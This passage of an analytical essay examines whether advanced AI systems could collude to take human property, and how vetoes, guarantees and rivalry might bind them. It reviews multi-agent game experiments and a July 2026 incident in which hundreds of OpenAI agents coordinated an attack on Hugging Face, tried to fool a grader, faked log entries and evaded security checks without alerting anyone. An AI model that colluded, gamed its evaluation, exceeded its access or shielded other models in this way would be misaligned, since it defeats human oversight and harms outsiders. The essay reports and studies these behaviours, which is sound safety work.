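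Guive treats secure property as a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. The argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by moving to a different focal point. Guive lists three alternatives that would exclude humans: property for a single dominant system, property for those with superhuman skill at coordinating, and property for AI systems only. A fourth would protect only the most capable. These four rules differ in how many AI systems would have reason to fear them.

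| Who may own property | Do people keep theirs? | Which AI systems have reason to fear the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | Yes | None |
| **One dominant system** | No | All the others |
| **Systems above some level of capability** | No | Any that might fall behind |
| **Systems with superhuman skill at coordinating** | No | Those that coordinate less well |
| **AI systems only** | No | None, if it is clear who counts as one |

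Only the last rule takes people's property without threatening any AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the systems to choose something like it. A person who sees a farmer taking eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares think one AI system would be no more alarmed to see another take things from humans. They add that humans did not respect the property of dodos and, until fairly recently, often did not respect the property of people from other cultures.

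Guive replies that most ways of dividing the world into two camps never lead to war, and asks why the line should run between people and machines instead of between mixed groups of both. A man who sells ice cream on a beach cannot match Amazon's lawyers or software, yet Amazon leaves him alone because both are subject to the same legal system. Even conquerors often let some owners keep their property. The British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948. Guive's clearest example of total expropriation that may have benefited the conquerors is the colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century. There, a technologically advanced society met a small, isolated one, and the two had no shared law and no authorities to negotiate. Guive infers that people would be in most danger from a separate and very powerful AI society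 that appeared suddenly.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends making the difference between humans and machines less prominent, and using the same institutions to keep the peace among machines and between machines and people. Mixed ownership would be one way to do this. If AI systems held shares in human companies and mortgages on human land, a rule that protected AI systems but let them seize human property would hurt some AI systems too. The leading systems might compensate those owners out of what they seized, but that would leave less to divide and add to their disagreements.

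An existing rule may also last because it came first. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the same participants and incentives can usually support several stable arrangements, some much better than others, and that habits and infrastructure may lock in whichever comes first. If property law already covered both people and AI systems when the systems became dominant, they would have to agree on a replacement before they could abandon it. A small group of leading systems that met regularly would be unusually well placed to reach that agreement, so the law would protect people better against many scattered AI systems than against a concert.

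### Whether the systems would hold together

A conspiracy also needs members that keep their agreements with each other. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that developers can make collusion among advanced AI systems hard to start and easy to break. He suggested that they use systems with different designs, training and tasks, restrict what the systems remember and whom they can contact, and have them check one another's work.

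A plot among AI systems is more likely to be exposed if it involves many systems and they differ from one another. If each system that learns of a plot has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, a plot among five systems has a 41 per cent chance of coming to light, and a plot among twenty has an 88 per cent chance. If all twenty are copies that make the same choice, the chance is only 10 per cent.

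People could also pay for information. If five systems plan to divide 100 units of human property equally, each expects 20. People could offer 30 to any system that exposes the others, and keep 70. But the informer has to believe that people will pay and will let it keep the payment, which is another reason for the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. The warning must also come while somebody can still act on it. In the earlier example of power shares, a leader that opposed the other four would have 16 per cent of all power, and they would have 64 per cent.

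Guive adds that even perfectly rational parties may fail to agree if they cannot reveal their strength without giving away an advantage, or cannot commit to keeping a promise. AI systems might build a joint enforcer for their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. Sharing their files would not prove that they were honest, because neural networks are opaque even to the AI systems built from them.

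Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to overcome this by inspecting one another's minds, or by redesigning themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) suggests that they might exchange internal representations directly, without first reducing them to words. Humans could not follow such a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans also could not tell an honest design for a joint enforcer from one that would cheat them.

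How well AI systems will be able to read one another is an open technical question. If they can't, an attempt to divide up human property may break down in quarrels over shares. If they can read one another but people can't read them, they will have the trust that a concert needs, and people will be left out of it. Drexler's safeguards are strongest while developers decide how the systems are built, trained and connected. Systems that controlled their own training and messages could remove most of those safeguards, though they would still disagree about who gets what.

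### Whether weaker members would defend people

A universal pact would include weak AI systems, which may have a reason to protect humans that the leading systems lack. The leading systems can expect a share of whatever is taken from humans, whereas a weak system may worry that it will be a later victim. Small states had this fear when Italy invaded Abyssinia (Ethiopia) in 1935. Haiti's delegate to the League of Nations, Alfred Nemours, told the other members never to forget that they might one day be "somebody's Ethiopia". Fear of the precedent gave small states a reason to join in the sanctions, but it did not give them the military strength to stop Italy.

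Other members of the League could see themselves in Abyssinia's place because it was a member too. But a pact that covers all its members can still leave out most of the people it affects. The Covenant protected British and French territory, including colonies whose inhabitants had mostly never agreed to belong to Britain or France. When French forces bombarded Damascus in 1925 to put down a revolt in Syria, which France governed under a League mandate, no member treated this as an attack on a fellow member.

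Suppose the five leading systems propose to take 100 units from people, and each of a hundred lesser systems owns 10 units. If the lesser systems regard people as fellow members, they will take the seizure as a sign that the strong may rob the weak. Each might then raise its estimate of its own chance of losing everything from 5 to 25 per cent, which adds 2 units to its expected loss. If they see a firm line between people and AI systems, each might raise its estimate only from 5 to 6 per cent, which adds 0.1 units.

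The leaders could try to keep the lesser systems silent by compensating them. If the line between AI systems and people is firm, compensating all hundred systems takes 10 units, far less than the 100 the leaders seize. If people count as members, it takes 200, twice what the leaders seize. The precedent argument can therefore be very strong or almost worthless, depending on whether the lesser systems see people as being in the same position as themselves.

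Even a frightened AI system might leave the work of protecting humans to others. People's membership in a collective security system would also have to rest on a test that AI systems had no reason to rewrite. One possible test, which people would pass, is the ability to make and keep an agreement. Guive cites an argument by the AI researcher Katja Grace that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them, whereas people and AI systems can talk to each other. Yudkowsky and Soares think the gap in speed and ability would matter more, since humans would seem little more than statues to a fast enough mind. A weaker AI system that was slow and outdated might have a particular interest in a test that did not depend on speed.

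Thus, only some members of a universal pact would have a better motive to protect people than the members of a concert, and only under one definition of a member. The leading systems would have the same reasons to make a bargain at people's expense in either arrangement.

### What could bind a concert to humans

A *seat* would give people a right to take part when the systems discussed human affairs. It would be useful only if people could choose and replace their representative, and if the representative had some way to check what the systems said. The great powers gave King Ferdinand of Naples a hearing in 1821, and he used it to welcome an invasion of his own country. AI systems might not need a representative who was already willing to betray people. Bengio and colleagues warn that a persuasive system could get its way in a hierarchical organisation by influencing a few leaders. Several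 delegates who reported to an elected body would therefore be safer than one.

A formal seat for humans would also need some power behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board of written options. They predict that the humans in the city would soon hold almost all the real power despite the laws. The comparison may exaggerate human weakness, because people, unlike mice, can understand a proposal and object to it. But it is right that formal rights give little protection when nobody has a reason to respect them.

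People can hold a veto only if they control something the systems cannot do without, such as power stations or chip factories, or can switch the systems off. The Security Council's permanent members have kept their vetoes because others could not easily do without those countries.

However, a means of controlling AI systems can itself provoke a takeover. In Saklakov's earlier example, cutting the chance of shutdown at each step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces the gain from seizing control, before subtracting any losses from the attempt, from about 49 times the system's reward per step to about 8 times. A veto limited to particular acts, such as taking inhabited land, should therefore be less dangerous to hold than a general power to shut the systems down. Saklakov also shows that no stable peace is possible between people and a system that would lose nothing by attempting a takeover,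 because people who understood this would try to shut it down first. For a human veto to last, a system would have to lose a lot by trying to seize control, and people would probably need other AI systems to impose that loss.

Under a *guarantee*, each of the leading systems would promise to defend people against any of the others. Belgium and Cracow both had such promises, but only Belgium's, whose guarantors were rivals, lasted. A guarantee of human safety would likewise need guarantors that lose something when another takes people's property. It would also need terms clear enough that nobody could deny a breach, even one short of an attack, such as slow pressure on food or energy supplies.

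The guarantors could put up deposits as well. Thompson mentions bonds for good behaviour among the penalties that might restrain a weaker system. Suppose a leading system would gain 20 units by breaking the guarantee and has a 60 per cent chance of losing its deposit if it does. The deposit must be worth more than 33 units to deter it. The deposit might be chips in a data centre that the system did not control. But if the other leading systems held the deposits, they could all agree to return them to one another and divide what they gained by breaking the guarantee.

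Once people could no longer enforce their rights alone, a seat, a veto or a guarantee would be worth something only if rivalry among the members made it so. At least one strong system would have to do better if people stayed independent than if it took a share of them. Dislike between the systems would not be enough, since Poland's neighbours were rivals and still divided it. A system might benefit from people's independence if they could move their work and savings to whichever system treated them best, as in Thompson's game of flight, or if they ran something that every system needed and none could safely let another own. A single complex of chip factories would be much harder to divide than farmland, just as the powers found Belgium harder to divide than Poland.

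People have some influence over these conditions while they still control how AI systems are built. They can keep several developers in business, avoid running every important service on one model, and include AI systems in the same body of law as humans. They would also have to keep rivalry between the systems from becoming too fierce. Systems too hostile to agree on how to divide up humans might fight instead, and people would be living near the data centres and power stations that each side wanted to destroy.

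## How present AI agents behave towards one another and towards violators

Today's AI agents are far weaker than the leading systems that these arguments concern, but researchers can observe their behaviour. Most are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) that can also take actions such as sending messages or running code. Experimenters put several of them in a game, set the payoffs and count how often they cooperate, punish or attack. The results can refute claims that AI agents will always cooperate or always betray one another. They are much less informative about stronger systems, which may have different goals and better options.

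### Paying to punish a free-rider

Both a concert and a universal pact need members that will give up something of their own to stop a violator. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this willingness in *Corrupted by Reasoning* with a public-goods game. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, whatever each had given. Each agent finished the round with 32 tokens if all seven gave everything, and with 20 if nobody gave anything. But with all seven in one group, each token in the pool returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it.

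Before contributing, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members received another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In a group of seven, an agent gained about 15.4 tokens by keeping all its tokens instead of contributing them. If the other six each spent one token punishing it, it lost 18, more than it had gained by free-riding. Each of the six would still be better off leaving the punishment to the others.

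The study compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. "Free-riding" in the table means giving five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
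| **Humans** | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | Near zero in the final rounds |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| **o1-mini (reasoning)** | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |
| **o1-preview (reasoning)** | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| **o3-mini, low effort (reasoning)** | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning)** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
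| **o3-mini, high effort (reasoning)** | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |

None of the four ordinary models free-rode, while o1-mini and o1-preview did so more than half the time. In their explanations, agents in groups that grew more cooperative appealed to the common good far more often, and agents in groups where cooperation broke down more often cited their own best strategy.

The title's claim that reasoning corrupts is too strong. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average contribution rose, while free-riding first fell and then increased. The researchers also ran o1-preview and o3-mini's high setting only once each. The results show that a model can reason well and still cooperate badly, which supports the broader argument by Trivedi and colleagues that greater capability will not bring cooperation by itself. But there is no evidence here that each improvement in reasoning makes cooperation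 worse, and developers have since replaced all these models with stronger ones.

The preference for rewards matters more for the choice between a concert and a pact. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the reverse. Rewards can keep willing contributors in a group, but they would not stop a system that expected to gain more from an attack than the others could pay it. Punishment was also unusually safe in this game. The agents were equally strong, and the experimenters renamed them every round, so a punished agent could not identify its punishers and take revenge. An agent that would spend one token to punish under those conditions might not fight an equally strong system that could destroy it.

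Earlier experiments left out this kind of paid enforcement. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, agents shared an exhaustible resource, and smaller models regularly used it up despite good intentions. In a 2025 study by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that cheated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this hurt them badly. Gemini's retaliation came from the injured party, as it also would under a balance of power, but a collective security pact needs third parties to punish violators as well.

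### Punishment that keeps prices high

Pricing programs have learned to punish without being instructed to. The best-known experiment, cited by Trivedi and colleagues, appears in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). It used simple learning programs, not language models. Each program set prices in a simulated market and gradually learned from its profits which prices earned the most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level.

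The experimenters then forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its price in response, and over the following rounds both returned to the high price. The threat of a price war made undercutting unprofitable.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found a similar result in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level when told to seek long-run profit. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

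These programs reliably enforced a rule against competing. Each served its owner as intended, at the customers' expense. This is a small example of a cartel that nobody planned, so stronger systems might also form one without a secret meeting. But the simulated customers could respond only by buying less, and no regulator was watching. The sellers were also few and similar, which makes this kind of cooperation easier. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a hundred very different systems would behave the same way.

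### Aggressors in simulated diplomacy and crises

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) put models into a security dilemma. In each round, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, with the outcomes ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model) each played 20 games in each of four versions, or 320 games in all.

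| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| **Two agents, unknown number of rounds** | 65% |
| **Three agents, unknown number of rounds** | 81.3% |
| **Two agents that knew there were ten rounds** | 100% |
| **Two agents that could exchange messages** | 42.5% |

Non-binding messages reduced war, which gives some support to the habit of meeting that the Concert of Europe relied on. But restraint was still unsafe, since the wars that broke out despite the messages more often began with one agent attacking while the other held back.

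The result for three agents seems to contradict Jervis, who thought a concert needed more than two powers. Part of the increase may come simply from having one more possible attacker. If each agent independently had a 41 per cent chance of attacking, war would break out in about 65 per cent of games with two agents and about 79 per cent with three. This estimate is rough, because both agents attacked together in about half the wars in the two-agent version, more often than independent choices would produce. More importantly, Chupilkin's game stopped at the first attack, so the third agent never had the chance to help a betrayed one.

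In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games that could last many turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible.

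If this held for stronger systems, it would count against any order that relies on threatening violators. But the design encouraged fighting, because one side had a risk-tolerant leader, some scenarios punished retreat, and every game produced a winner. Deadlines also changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 seemed passive and lost all its games when there was no deadline, but it became aggressive and won 75 per cent of the games that had one. A test without deadlines would have missed this change, and tests of stronger systems could miss similar ones.

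Unlike a two-player game, the board game Diplomacy allows coalitions, because seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes two games between language models of different strength. In one, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that a weaker model playing Italy withdraw its forces in return for peace. Italy complied fully with their agreements, and France invaded anyway. In the other, Kimi-K2 was the weaker side and gave in to demands from OpenAI's o3, which later eliminated it. These cases show that a model may treat submission as an opportunity, as the great powers sometimes did, but they are only illustrations and can't show how often this happens.

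In a game that Alex Duffy described for the online publication Every in June 2025, o3 secretly organised a coalition against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was close to winning. Claude Opus 4, Gemini's ally, changed sides after o3 promised a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. o3 then turned on Claude and won. This was an example of a balance of power, because the players stopped the leader when it was about to beat them, and the organiser wanted to take its place.

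A strong member coercing a weak one inside an alliance is closer to a violator within a concert. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. If the two bargain alone, the payoffs favour the United States applying pressure and Denmark accepting. If other NATO members can respond, each wants to enforce the rule only if enough others will, so the theory predicts a tipping point. This prediction comes from the payoffs, and language models may not follow it. The study raises the possibility that they react to names such as "United States" and "Russia" instead of reasoning about the game.

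Research on larger groups has barely begun. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls the analysis of how LLM agents form coalitions "conspicuously absent from the literature". There is therefore little evidence on whether many agents would join against an aggressor that has not attacked them, which is the behaviour a universal pact would need most.

### Seven hundred agents and no alarm

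Evidence on a much larger scale came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills. Each agent was meant to work alone on a practice target, but flaws in the test made many of the tasks impossible. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

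OpenAI let investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that most of the attackers were trying to learn how an automated grader would score their tasks so that they could fool it, although the grader did not exist in the form they expected.

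The figure of 700 out of 1,200 understates participation because the agents did not all run at the same time. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 per cent quickly joined. Much of the board's other activity consisted of different attempts to cheat, and a few agents kept to their own tasks, so agents that stayed out of the attack did not necessarily object to it.

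Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR found one that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its illegitimate access. One agent gave this reason for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

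One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset through an account it had no right to use, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first obeyed. The name on the veto matches that of an agent that had helped gain access to Hugging Face. It seems that an agent could enforce one ethical limit while breaking a more important one.

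No agent raised an alarm outside the message board. METR searched all the records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting people or reporting the misconduct. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. A few took their concerns to the board instead, treating the misbehaving group as the proper authority.

If each of the 1,200 agents had acted independently, with even a 1 per cent chance of alerting people, about twelve would have done so, and the chance that none would was about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was much lower or their choices were not independent. Both are likely, since about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model.

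The agents made rules for themselves. They assigned owners to shared work, called for a "hold" when others should wait, and allowed vetoes. Some began signing their messages cryptographically after confusion over names caused mistakes. They didn't all follow the rules equally well. One agent waited for objections before taking over from an absent agent, while another allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead.

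METR noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work, unlike the reasoning models in the public-goods game. Some agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in the test, because the results might help the other agents. When one of these agents tried to delay, another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little left to lose and that hundreds would benefit. Such loyalty would make a concert or a pact work very well, but in this case it served a group that was attacking an outsider.

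METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the records, but those it saw were small tests of ways to deceive the grader. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Press reports that the agents falsified logs to hide the break-in therefore need some qualification, though METR could not rule out better-concealed deception.

No agent ended the attack. On 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

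The case shows that copies of a model can organise themselves on a large scale without orders, and that nearly all of them may join in wrongdoing. It doesn't show that systems from rival companies would do the same. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and one of its researchers noted that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The impossible tasks also gave the agents a reason to cheat. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. A stronger system might report misconduct if it had an easy way to do so, or it might hide its own misconduct more carefully.

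### Reporting another model when asked

An agent that never volunteers reports of violations may still report them when assigned to do so. METR had too many records to read by hand, so it gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The model found extensive evidence of cheating, security evasion and deception, including by copies of itself.

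The analyst was lenient, however. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious material to Hugging Face under a harmless description. When METR asked a second copy to check the summary, it suggested that the first had overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. METR saw no specific sign that the analysts were lying, but said it might not have noticed if they were.

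Older research found a related bias in settings that involved no misconduct. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models tended to score their own writing above other texts that human judges considered equally good. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tested group loyalty more directly, examining whether division into groups alone made agents favour their own side and how this changed when the experimenters presented the others as humans. The bias it describes depends on what agents believe about the other party. If stronger systems behaved similarly, a system's promise to treat people fairly would be only as reliable as its belief that it was dealing with people.

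None of this shows that models deliberately shield one another. An AI analyst may repeat an agent's excuses because it summarises uncritically, and it might do the same with a human's. But the effect on an inspection would be similar. Drexler's proposal to have differently built systems check one another would help, but people would also need to check some of the findings. METR's experience suggests that this is hard when the records run to many millions of words.

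### Who set the rules and who benefited

| Evidence | What agents enforced | Who set the rule | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public-goods games** | Contributing to the pool, mostly through rewards | Agents, using sanctions that experimenters provided | The game had none |
| **Pricing experiments** | Not undercutting a rival | Nobody; the programs learned it | Customers paid more |
| **Diplomacy and crisis games** | No general rule; a coalition stopped one leading player | The players, for their own advantage | Weak players that complied were still attacked |
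| **Reporting on other models: the July attack** | Holds, vetoes and promises to the group | The agents themselves | Hugging Face suffered; one dataset owner avoided a deceptive email |
| **Reporting on other models: METR's review** | Disclosure of misconduct, with a lenient bias | Human investigators | The public learned what had happened |

Agents in these cases could often hold one another to a rule. Programs that could not communicate defended a high price, and hundreds of agents improvised a working organisation within days. Outsiders clearly benefited in only two cases. In one, an agent cast a single veto during the attack but apparently went on helping with it. In the other, METR's review, people chose the question, supplied the records and could check at least some of the answers.
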